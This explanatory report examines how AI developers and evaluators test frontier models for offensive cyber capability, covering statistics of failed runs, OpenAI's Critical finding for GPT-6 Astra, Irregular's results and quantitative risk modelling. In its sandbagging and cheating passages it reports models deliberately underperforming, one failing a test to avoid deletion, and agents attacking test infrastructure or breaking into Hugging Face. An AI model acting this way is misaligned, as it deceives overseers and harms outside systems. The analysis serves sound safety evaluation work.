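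When the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound. OpenAI describes the results of all its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra this way, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more ability. The description is reasonable, but it makes inability harder to show. A lower bound of 20% does not show that a model is below a threshold of 40% unless the developer also has reasons to believe that the gap between the measured score and the model's actual ability is small.

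A score that stops rising as the token budget grows may mean that the model has reached the limit of its ability, but there are other possible causes. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens. The researchers think that Sonnet had reached its limit, whereas Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. Scores can also level off because of a time limit, a scaffold that handles long records badly, or an agent that keeps repeating itself. The study used one simple scaffold throughout, so the researchers treat even the high-budget results as a conservative lower bound.

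Extra spending doesn't always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with the budget, while a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. The defensive agents often kept searching after they had missed the key clue. The study calculated results at lower budgets by cutting off completed runs, so it compared all budgets on the same runs. A developer that has paid for long runs can therefore usually report how success varies with budget at little extra cost.

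### Counting several attempts

Testers can also spend a larger budget on more attempts. Wei and colleagues list how many attempts earlier cyber tests allowed: 3 in the original Cybench study, 10 in the British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate for one task is:

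pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If a model succeeds once in 12 runs, its pass@1 is 8%, its pass@4 is 33% and its pass@12 is 100%. All three figures describe the same 12 runs, so a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell whether the model is reliable or got lucky once.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure is usually the relevant one for an inability argument, provided that the attacker can start again after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on their own computer, from targets that record earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account. They count only one attempt for the second kind.

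It is also unclear how testers should divide a fixed token budget among attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the ten short attempts raised average scores by 3 to 28 percentage points, and newer models tended to gain less. On two of the benchmarks, some of the newest models did worse with short attempts. The study did not make this comparison for cyber tasks, so a developer can't assume that either method brings out the most ability.

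### What a run of failures supports

Suppose that the testers have used a large budget and a good scaffold, and the model has failed every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is where the 26% figure for ten failures comes from. Statisticians call the figure a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

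The last column of the table shows what such a rate would mean for an attacker with ten independent attempts.

| Runs, all failed | Highest true success rate still compatible | Attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 585 | 0.5% | 5% |

A model could therefore fail ten times and still be almost certain to succeed for a patient attacker. To lower the upper limit on that attacker's chance of success to 5%, the developer would need about 585 failures on a single task. At $10 per run, this would cost almost $6,000, and a suite of 40 such tasks would cost more than $230,000.

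Published cyber tests use far fewer runs. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute gave Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 about 15 runs each with up to 10 million tokens, but only about five each with up to 100 million. None of the models completed the range. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. The shorter runs do not lower this limit, because no model has completed the range with so few tokens. Only runs that had a realistic chance of success should count towards n.

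The institute reported that the first Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but did not report the number of attempts, so a reader cannot calculate a bound on the model's success rate.

Combining results across tasks makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model fails ten times on each of 40 tasks, the 400 failures imply an average success rate below 0.75%. But the model could have a 26% chance of success on one task and none on the others, which averages 0.65%. If that one task represents a step an attacker needs, the average is misleading.

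A similar calculation applies to the choice of tasks. Irregular reported that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its seven hardest vulnerability challenges. Even if those seven were a random sample of similar problems, the models might still be able to solve up to 35% of such problems.

All these bounds account only for chance. They hold only if the tested conditions match the attacker's and the success rate stays the same from run to run. If the agent lacks a necessary tool, it will fail a thousand times and the bound will fall below 1%, but that bound won't apply to an attacker who has the tool. The bound will be just as uninformative if the model holds back in every run.

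### Sandbagging and test awareness

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the frontier models of the time "very unlikely to be capable" of sandbagging. Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning, since it would be hard for a model trained on correct solutions to keep hiding its ability unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped. A developer could look for such jumps by tracking how performance changes across a family of models. They also note that the argument could fail because the training examples may not suit the model, or the training may not carry over to new tasks.

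*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that models now often recognise tests, and that in UK government testing Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, can underperform in tests without being detected.

There is less evidence that models sandbag without instructions. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK institute's findings, reported in January that there was no evidence yet of spontaneous sandbagging. However, IAPS describes a model that deliberately failed a test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. One case does not show how common the behaviour is. But the claim that frontier models are unable to sandbag is out of date, so a developer can no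 longer use it to leave sandbagging out of the argument.

A CTF task looks like an exercise. A model may notice this and still do its best, but it may also underperform deliberately, which adds a possible explanation for a low score. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that test awareness undermines evaluations as evidence, and that more capable models will probably hide this awareness better. UK AISI gives rising awareness as one reason to interpret its own results cautiously, though those results come from tests of whether models sabotage safety research, not from hacking tests.

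Recent progress also weakens the template's evidence from trends. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends for cyber tasks, so a developer cannot assume that improvement is gradual when arguing that no sudden jump has occurred. The finding does not suggest that either model was sandbagging.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers could not reliably identify models trained to underperform, but that further training on a single correct example restored each model's full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in the score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters little for an inability argument, which is based on the score after training, whatever the reason for the earlier score.

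Two limits are more serious. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that deliberately underperform without being trained to. The corrective training also had to use examples of the task being tested, and the study covered tasks with clear right answers. A correct example of a long attack on a simulated network may be expensive to produce, and for the hardest problems there may be none.

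Goemans and colleagues seem to understate the importance of sandbagging when they consider it less relevant to safety cases that deal only with misuse. If a model hides an ability from testers but later uses it for a criminal customer, the criminal benefits just as they would from an ability the testers had overlooked.

### Reviewing how the test was run

Goemans and colleagues want testers to document their elicitation, whatever level is required, and want someone independent to review that report together with the transcripts, the full records of individual runs. A score of zero looks the same whether the model tried seriously and failed, refused, met a broken tool or ran out of tokens, but a reviewer can usually tell from the transcript which of these happened.

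A model can fail a test because of an error in the test itself. UK AISI describes a cyber test that it accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A less persistent model might have just failed, and the result would have looked like evidence of inability.

Automatic scoring can cause similar problems. OpenAI found that the public grader for one vulnerability benchmark could not accurately determine which flaw a model had triggered, which limited how high scores could go. The company improved the grading and told the benchmark's maintainer.

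Reviewers have to check successes as well. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so the result overstated what the model had shown. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Runs can be too long for people to read in full, so testers also use AI systems to review them. UK AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating, and estimated how many cases it missed by comparing its results with cases people had found by hand. The institute still treats the monitor's count as a lower bound. A developer who relies on automated review to rule out spurious failures needs a similar estimate, because a review that finds none may have missed them.

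Outside reviewers may also see less of a model's reasoning than the developer does. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated cyber runs. Reviewers could still see the model's actions, but they had less evidence about why it chose them or gave up. Even a complete transcript would not rule out sandbagging, given OpenAI's finding on undetected underperformance.

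Independent re-runs can reveal mistakes that a transcript does not show. A second team that repeats the same tasks with its own setup may find that the first team's scaffold was limiting the model's performance. A team with different tasks can check whether the conclusion holds more widely. For example, the institute and Irregular each used their own private tests, and both found that larger budgets raised scores. Repeating the runs matters even when there are no mistakes, because agents' results vary so much from run to run.

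Goemans and colleagues also accept more indirect evidence, such as compliance with METR's elicitation guidelines or an audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An audit can show that a company has a process for checking its tests, but it is weak evidence that the testers found a good prompt or built an effective scaffold.

A record of the elicitation work is more useful, particularly if it shows what the testers tried, in what order, and how much each change raised the score. The low score is more credible if several rounds of serious work brought no improvement. If the last change to the scaffold still added ten percentage points, the testers stopped too early.

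## Comparing results with a developer's capability threshold

Once testers trust a score, the developer has to decide what it means under its safety framework. A performance threshold is a number, but most developers describe their capability thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether, for example, solving 86 of 226 hacking challenges amounts to an ability to attack "many hardened" systems. Some frameworks have no cyber threshold.

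### Cyber thresholds in the current frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do this by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

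A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition requires the model, without human intervention, to find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and write "functional" exploits for them. The exploits must be "of all severity levels" and work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The end-to-end condition requires the model to plan and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only the overall goal.

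OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It reasons that a High model makes existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented one. By severe harm, OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are badly hurt, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

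OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence, automated tests and "deep dives". For the automated tests, it chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability level. Deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators, then check the automated results. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no score determines it alone. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outsiders may supply evidence or opinions but have no part in making the decision.

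In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by the 2025 thresholds.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high. It also objects that High requires automation, although AI could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automates their work. This objection matters when OpenAI's framework is combined with the template by Goemans and colleagues, which concerns whether a model would lift a data analyst to the level of an apprentice. A model might do that while still needing the analyst at every step,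 so a finding that it is below High does not rule out that uplift.

Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' capabilities into tiers. It published the framework to meet a legal requirement.

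In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, which is close to a safety case. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must cover the dangers in the table and may cover others. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

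Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 even though this policy has no cyber threshold. Readers therefore have no such threshold to use when checking whether a decision like this followed from the policy.

Google DeepMind does have a formal threshold for cyber uplift, with an early-warning level below it. The warning gives the company time to prepare, and a model can trigger it without reaching the threshold, as the tests described earlier showed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers with some sort of capability threshold, including all three of these companies. It notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

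### Ruling out, failing to rule out and finding present

A developer that has finished testing can reach one of three conclusions about a capability threshold, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability (ruled out) | Failures under strong testing, by a comfortable margin | Go ahead without the safeguards that the threshold would require |
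| The model may have the ability (not ruled out) | Results that leave both answers open | Take precautions now and test further |
| The model has the ability (found present) | Demonstrations of the ability itself | Apply the required safeguards and stop relying on inability |

A developer needs an upper bound on what a model can do to rule out an ability, but only a lower bound to show that the model has it. A single genuine success can therefore be better evidence than a hundred failures, if it is the kind of success the threshold describes.

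A developer that had run no tests could truthfully say of any model that a capability was "not ruled out". The phrase is informative only when the developer has tested seriously and the results were too strong to dismiss. Even then, it justifies precautions but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Precautions that prove unnecessary waste time and money, but if the model has the capability and the developer waits for proof, a dangerous model may already be running without adequate protection.

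OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains all three conclusions. In biology, the model scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests for Critical, so OpenAI ruled that level out. On one of them, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The model scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative, and laboratory studies could still change the assessment. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treats the model as High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI found that the model had reached Critical.

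Ruling out a capability threshold gets harder as models improve, and Anthropic has had this difficulty outside cybersecurity too. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In effect, it took some of the precautions suited to a "not ruled out" result while concluding that the model was below the threshold.

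### From High to Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. One reason, reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), was that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

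When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, it decided that the model had not reached the Critical threshold. This was an inability argument based on failed attempts. Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but in testing it could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It did not claim to have found that Astra had Critical capability. OpenAI tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

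Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Many workloads remained paused as a precaution, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitored. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face as well as the cyber finding, so the finding does not account for the whole delay.

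The 2025 framework's instruction for Critical was stricter and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August it was still planning the update, and some development continued under the tighter controls. This complied with the instruction only if those controls met the Critical standard, which the framework had not defined.

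On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with extra safeguards and limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The threshold had not changed since 7 August, so OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" because of the new evidence.

### ExploitBench and contamination

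OpenAI's first piece of evidence is a perfect score on ExploitBench. This benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the later fix, and must build an exploit. The benchmark awards credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A flaw counts as fully solved if any of the model's five attempts completes the final step.

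OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. This means the model achieved full code execution at least once on every task, but it doesn't show that the model could do so reliably. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts at each task would have a 97% chance of solving any given task at least once in five independent attempts, and about a 27% chance of a perfect score across all 41.

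A perfect score also could not show that the model meets the zero-day condition. The benchmark describes the flaws, so the model did not have to discover them, and all 41 are in one piece of software, V8. The test keeps many of V8's normal protections but does not include a complete browser.

OpenAI itself also raised the problem of contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or their solutions appear in the model's training data. In the Cybench runs described earlier, agents instead looked up answers on the internet during the test. Testers can prevent such lookups by cutting off internet access, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned.

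In an example from OpenAI, Astra received the description and fix for a 2023 flaw but failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, published in 2024, and used it to run code on the target. The benchmark counted this as a success, although Astra had failed the assigned task.

An attacker could still benefit from a model's memory of a known flaw, because many organisations are slow to install updates. But that memory does not show that the model meets the zero-day condition, which concerns unknown flaws. Contamination therefore weakens a finding that an ability is present more than a finding that it is absent.

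A developer could abuse this point by dismissing every inconveniently high score as contaminated, so it has to test for contamination when it suspects it. OpenAI did this by building a new set of tasks.

### The rebuilt benchmark

The new set contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a company blog, puts Astra's score at 39% on the new set, compared with 100% on the original.

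Contamination is not the only possible cause of the drop, because the two scores were probably calculated differently. If each of the 20 flaws were marked solved or unsolved, the score would be a multiple of 5%, so 39% probably averages several attempts per flaw or includes partial credit, whereas the original score counts the best of five attempts. If Astra succeeded in 39% of its attempts at every flaw, it would have a 92% chance of solving any given flaw at least once in five attempts. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. The two scores suggest that the perfect score was inflated, but they don't show by how much.

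In the most important result from the rebuilt set, Astra discovered two zero-days in V8 during the runs and used them in its exploits. The benchmark was not designed to produce this result. As in the contaminated task, the model used flaws other than the ones it had been given, but nobody had reported these flaws, so it could not have been reproducing a public account. OpenAI began disclosing both to the software's maintainers. The discoveries show that the model can find zero-days in a well-protected program, though both were again in V8.

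### Other automated tests

OpenAI's remaining benchmarks cover more software. ExploitGym has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model is given a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn them into a working exploit. The scoring is stricter than ExploitBench's because partial progress gets no credit and an AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. That check would have ruled out the success from memory. Astra again did better than Sol, especially when the models had few tokens.

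Cheating could distort these scores. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running ExploitGym. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the challenge. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. The version of ExploitGym in OpenAI's system card keeps the test environment offline, partly to prevent such shortcuts.

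SRE-Bench avoids contamination by using private material. The model must analyse 262 compiled programs without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. This is strong evidence of skill at analysing software, but the task is only one step in an attack.

Sandbox Bench comes closest to the zero-day condition. OpenAI gave the models 22 targets similar to software in its own internal systems, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 targets and Sol broke one. Astra broke 4 of the 5 programs that run code, 5 of the 14 that read files, and 1 of the 3 that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI notes that its security also relies on stronger barriers around this software. Success on Sandbox Bench is therefore not the same as breaking a fully protected system.

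OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag suite and another benchmark, the automated tests it had used to judge High, because models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. A test that can show whether a model has reached one capability level may be no use for judging the next.

### The expert-led assessments

None of these benchmarks tested whether Astra could break into a complete, current product by itself. OpenAI's security experts tested this by asking the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in two widely used targets, a browser and an operating-system kernel.

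In most vulnerability research with AI, a person chooses where to look and steers the agent away from dead ends. Here the experts could supervise only for safety and to validate results, and could not offer ideas or influence the research direction. The model had the source code, ordinary analysis tools and internet access. It ran in OpenAI's Codex software at a very high reasoning setting and could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

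Astra first broke into a copy of the browser that lacked some protections, and then into the official release, taking 41 hours in all. According to OpenAI, opening a web page was enough to let the attack escape the browser's sandbox (the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer) and run commands on the machine. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

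These results fit the zero-day condition much better than any benchmark score does, because the flaws were new, the software was real and the model worked largely alone. Between the two browser results, a person corrected the target but did not suggest a method.

The evidence is also limited to two targets. The attack on the operating system assumes that the attacker can already run programs on the machine, for example through a stolen account. OpenAI does not state the total number of targets or attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. It is also withholding the product names and exploit details while the flaws may remain unfixed. This is responsible, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the configurations deserve to be called hardened.

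### FrontierCyber

The evaluator Irregular tested the same model more systematically. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that individual zero-day discoveries are hard to reproduce or compare between models, and so cannot replace proper measurement. The same objection applies to OpenAI's expert-led assessments.

FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a fixed, verifiable objective but no planted flaw or prepared route to it. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge before the runs. It had also used the suite on Astra's predecessor, in its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It compared the two models on the same set of challenges.

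| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Below the Elite level, the difficulty labels did not predict success well. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Estimates of difficulty may not match how hard a task is for a model, which is also a problem for the template's advice to test the easiest risk models. Failure on the seven Elite challenges is therefore weaker evidence of a general limit than the label implies, and some of those targets may have had no flaw that anyone could find.

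Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. One database flaw would let someone without a login read and change data in a widely used cloud service. A less serious flaw, in a mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. However, Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

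OpenAI found that its model could defeat hardened systems, but Irregular, an independent evaluator, never saw it defeat a "fully hardened" one. OpenAI's framework places attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets under its High threshold and attacks on "hardened" targets under Critical. Neither threshold uses the phrase "fully hardened". If that phrase describes a stricter standard, a model could fail to defeat fully hardened systems and still be Critical. Neither company defines its terms precisely enough for a reader to tell which one applies to a particular system.

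The browser tests show how much the configuration matters. Irregular turned off the browser's sandbox in its test and notes that a complete attack would need a second exploit to escape it. OpenAI reports that Astra did escape its target's sandbox. The difference could come from the task, since Irregular's challenge gave the model no chance to show whether it could escape a sandbox.

The test conditions also differed. OpenAI's model had internet access, many subordinate agents and up to 41 hours on the browser, while Irregular ran its tests in isolated environments without public internet access. The inference-scaling studies found that larger budgets and better tools raise scores, so OpenAI's setup probably drew out more of the model's ability. An attacker with similar resources could do the same, so the stronger setup is the relevant one for judging whether a model reaches the threshold.

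The two accounts therefore do not contradict each other. If OpenAI's results are genuine, Astra can defeat some hardened targets, even though it failed against others. But the zero-day condition requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, and Irregular's results count against the finding that Astra meets it. A model that could break most hardened systems should have broken at least one of Irregular's, unless the setup held it back. On the published evidence, Astra can defeat some products with their normal protections on, but it is uncertain how many more it could defeat.

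The end-to-end condition might have provided another route to Critical, since a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. OpenAI does not state which one it relied on, but its plain-language summary describes finding unknown flaws and exploiting them in many well-protected systems, which closely matches the zero-day condition. Some of Irregular's results are relevant to end-to-end attacks. Astra's average success rate in Irregular's long scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Whether those scenarios involved novel strategies or hardened targets is again a matter of judgement. UK AISI's Zero Energy results are also relevant to the end-to-end condition, but they came three months after the finding.

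### What the scores settled and what the experts judged

The wording of the zero-day condition can be compared with the evidence phrase by phrase.

| Wording of the threshold | Main evidence | How much rested on expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Functional" exploits | Automatic checks that the model ran code or recovered a flag | Little |
| "Zero-day" | Discoveries in V8, Sandbox Bench and the two expert-led targets | Some: experts have to confirm that a flaw is new |
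| "Of all severity levels" | Flaws ranging from altered text messages to control of a whole computer | Most: no test measures this directly |
| "Many" systems | A browser, a kernel, 10 Sandbox Bench targets and Irregular's findings | Most: the framework gives no minimum number |
| "Hardened" | Official releases with their normal protections on | Most: experts rejected the first browser result on this ground |
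| "Real-world critical systems" | Widely used software, but no reported test on a power station or hospital | Most |
| "Without human intervention" | Test rules that barred experts from helping | Some |

The scores showed that Astra was far more capable than Sol and could turn flaws into working exploits. They also gave OpenAI a reason to investigate further: the announcement of 7 August cites internal evaluations before expert assessments. But no score could have produced the final finding, because OpenAI's system card states an indicative threshold for each biology test and none for the cyber tests. Instead, experts judged that a browser and a kernel, together with the other results, were enough to count as "many hardened real-world critical systems".

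A purely numerical threshold would be easier to check, but this case shows the danger of relying on one. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score above 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have crossed the threshold partly because of flaws it may have remembered. With the same cut-off on the rebuilt set, its score of 39% would have kept it well below Critical, even though it had just found two zero-days.

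Judgement can take such things into account, but outsiders have difficulty checking it. Here OpenAI's conclusion delayed its own product and obliged it to add safeguards, so there is less reason than usual to suspect it of playing down its model's abilities. But the same threshold wording would also have supported a different decision. A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have argued that two products are not many, and quoted Irregular's observation that no attack on a fully hardened target had succeeded.

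## Putting numbers on the risk and on confidence in the argument

OpenAI had to decide how many broken systems count as "many", and the top claim of the template depends on an even vaguer word, "unacceptable". Thresholds set in words like these are qualitative, while a quantitative threshold is set as a number, such as a 1% chance of losses above $1 billion in a year. Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a frontier model against a quantitative one. In their view, connecting test scores to such a number would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that does not exist. They accept that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it more honest.

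Without numbers, two people can agree that a risk is acceptable while one imagines losses of $10 million and the other $10 billion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says developers should explicitly estimate the probability and size of the harm for every risk model. It gave a score of 9% for risk modelling method to one framework whose High and Critical thresholds are worded like OpenAI's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls for models that trace each path from an AI system's abilities to actual harm and put a probability on every step. Such a model could be used to estimate the chance that a system causes more than a given amount of harm within a given time.

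### From a benchmark score to a probability

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, ran an early pilot study to put numbers on the risk of cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large American company, install malware on its systems, and then steal data or demand a ransom. The study covered only one step, developing and deploying the malware once the phishing has worked. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at this step at 25% for criminals without help from a language model.

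In a two-hour online workshop, security experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed using a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Using a version of the Delphi method, each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed the reasons for it in one of two groups, and then revised it.

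The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with early-2025 models, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve every Cybench task. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. On the second-hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining experts in the other gave 33%.

The two groups disagreed about what the tasks show. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that CTF tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more CTF tasks would not settle the disagreement, and they recommend tests closer to the real attack,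 such as uplift experiments.

The numbers are weak evidence. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. Discussion also moved experts' estimates towards those of their own group. One expert went from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. The gap between the groups may therefore depend partly on how the experts were grouped. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Participants also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve a task once or every time, which matters a great deal in an inability argument.

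The mapping also can no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview has almost reached Cybench's maximum score, so the 40–65% range would apply to all of them.

### Nine models of yearly losses

SaferAI followed the pilot with a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It covers whole attacks and expresses the risk in dollars per year. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. For each of nine scenarios, the researchers multiply four factors:

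R = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a successful attack. The researchers use a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK to divide an attack into tactics, such as getting into the network or moving between machines. They assume that the attack fails if any necessary tactic fails, so P is the product of the chances that each necessary tactic succeeds.

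For a scenario in which ransomware groups attack small companies without useful AI, the researchers estimate that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected loss is about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculate that each group member would earn about $210,000 a year in ransoms before costs, which they find plausible. But the public data behind such estimates are poor. For example, one security company's figure for the average ransom payment was about four times another's.

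The next step is to estimate how AI would change each factor. Nine of the 43 security experts approached did this for the ransomware scenario. The researchers told them the hardest task a model could solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a plausible range. This took so long that for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of five different security experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The researchers then drew random values from the estimates many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

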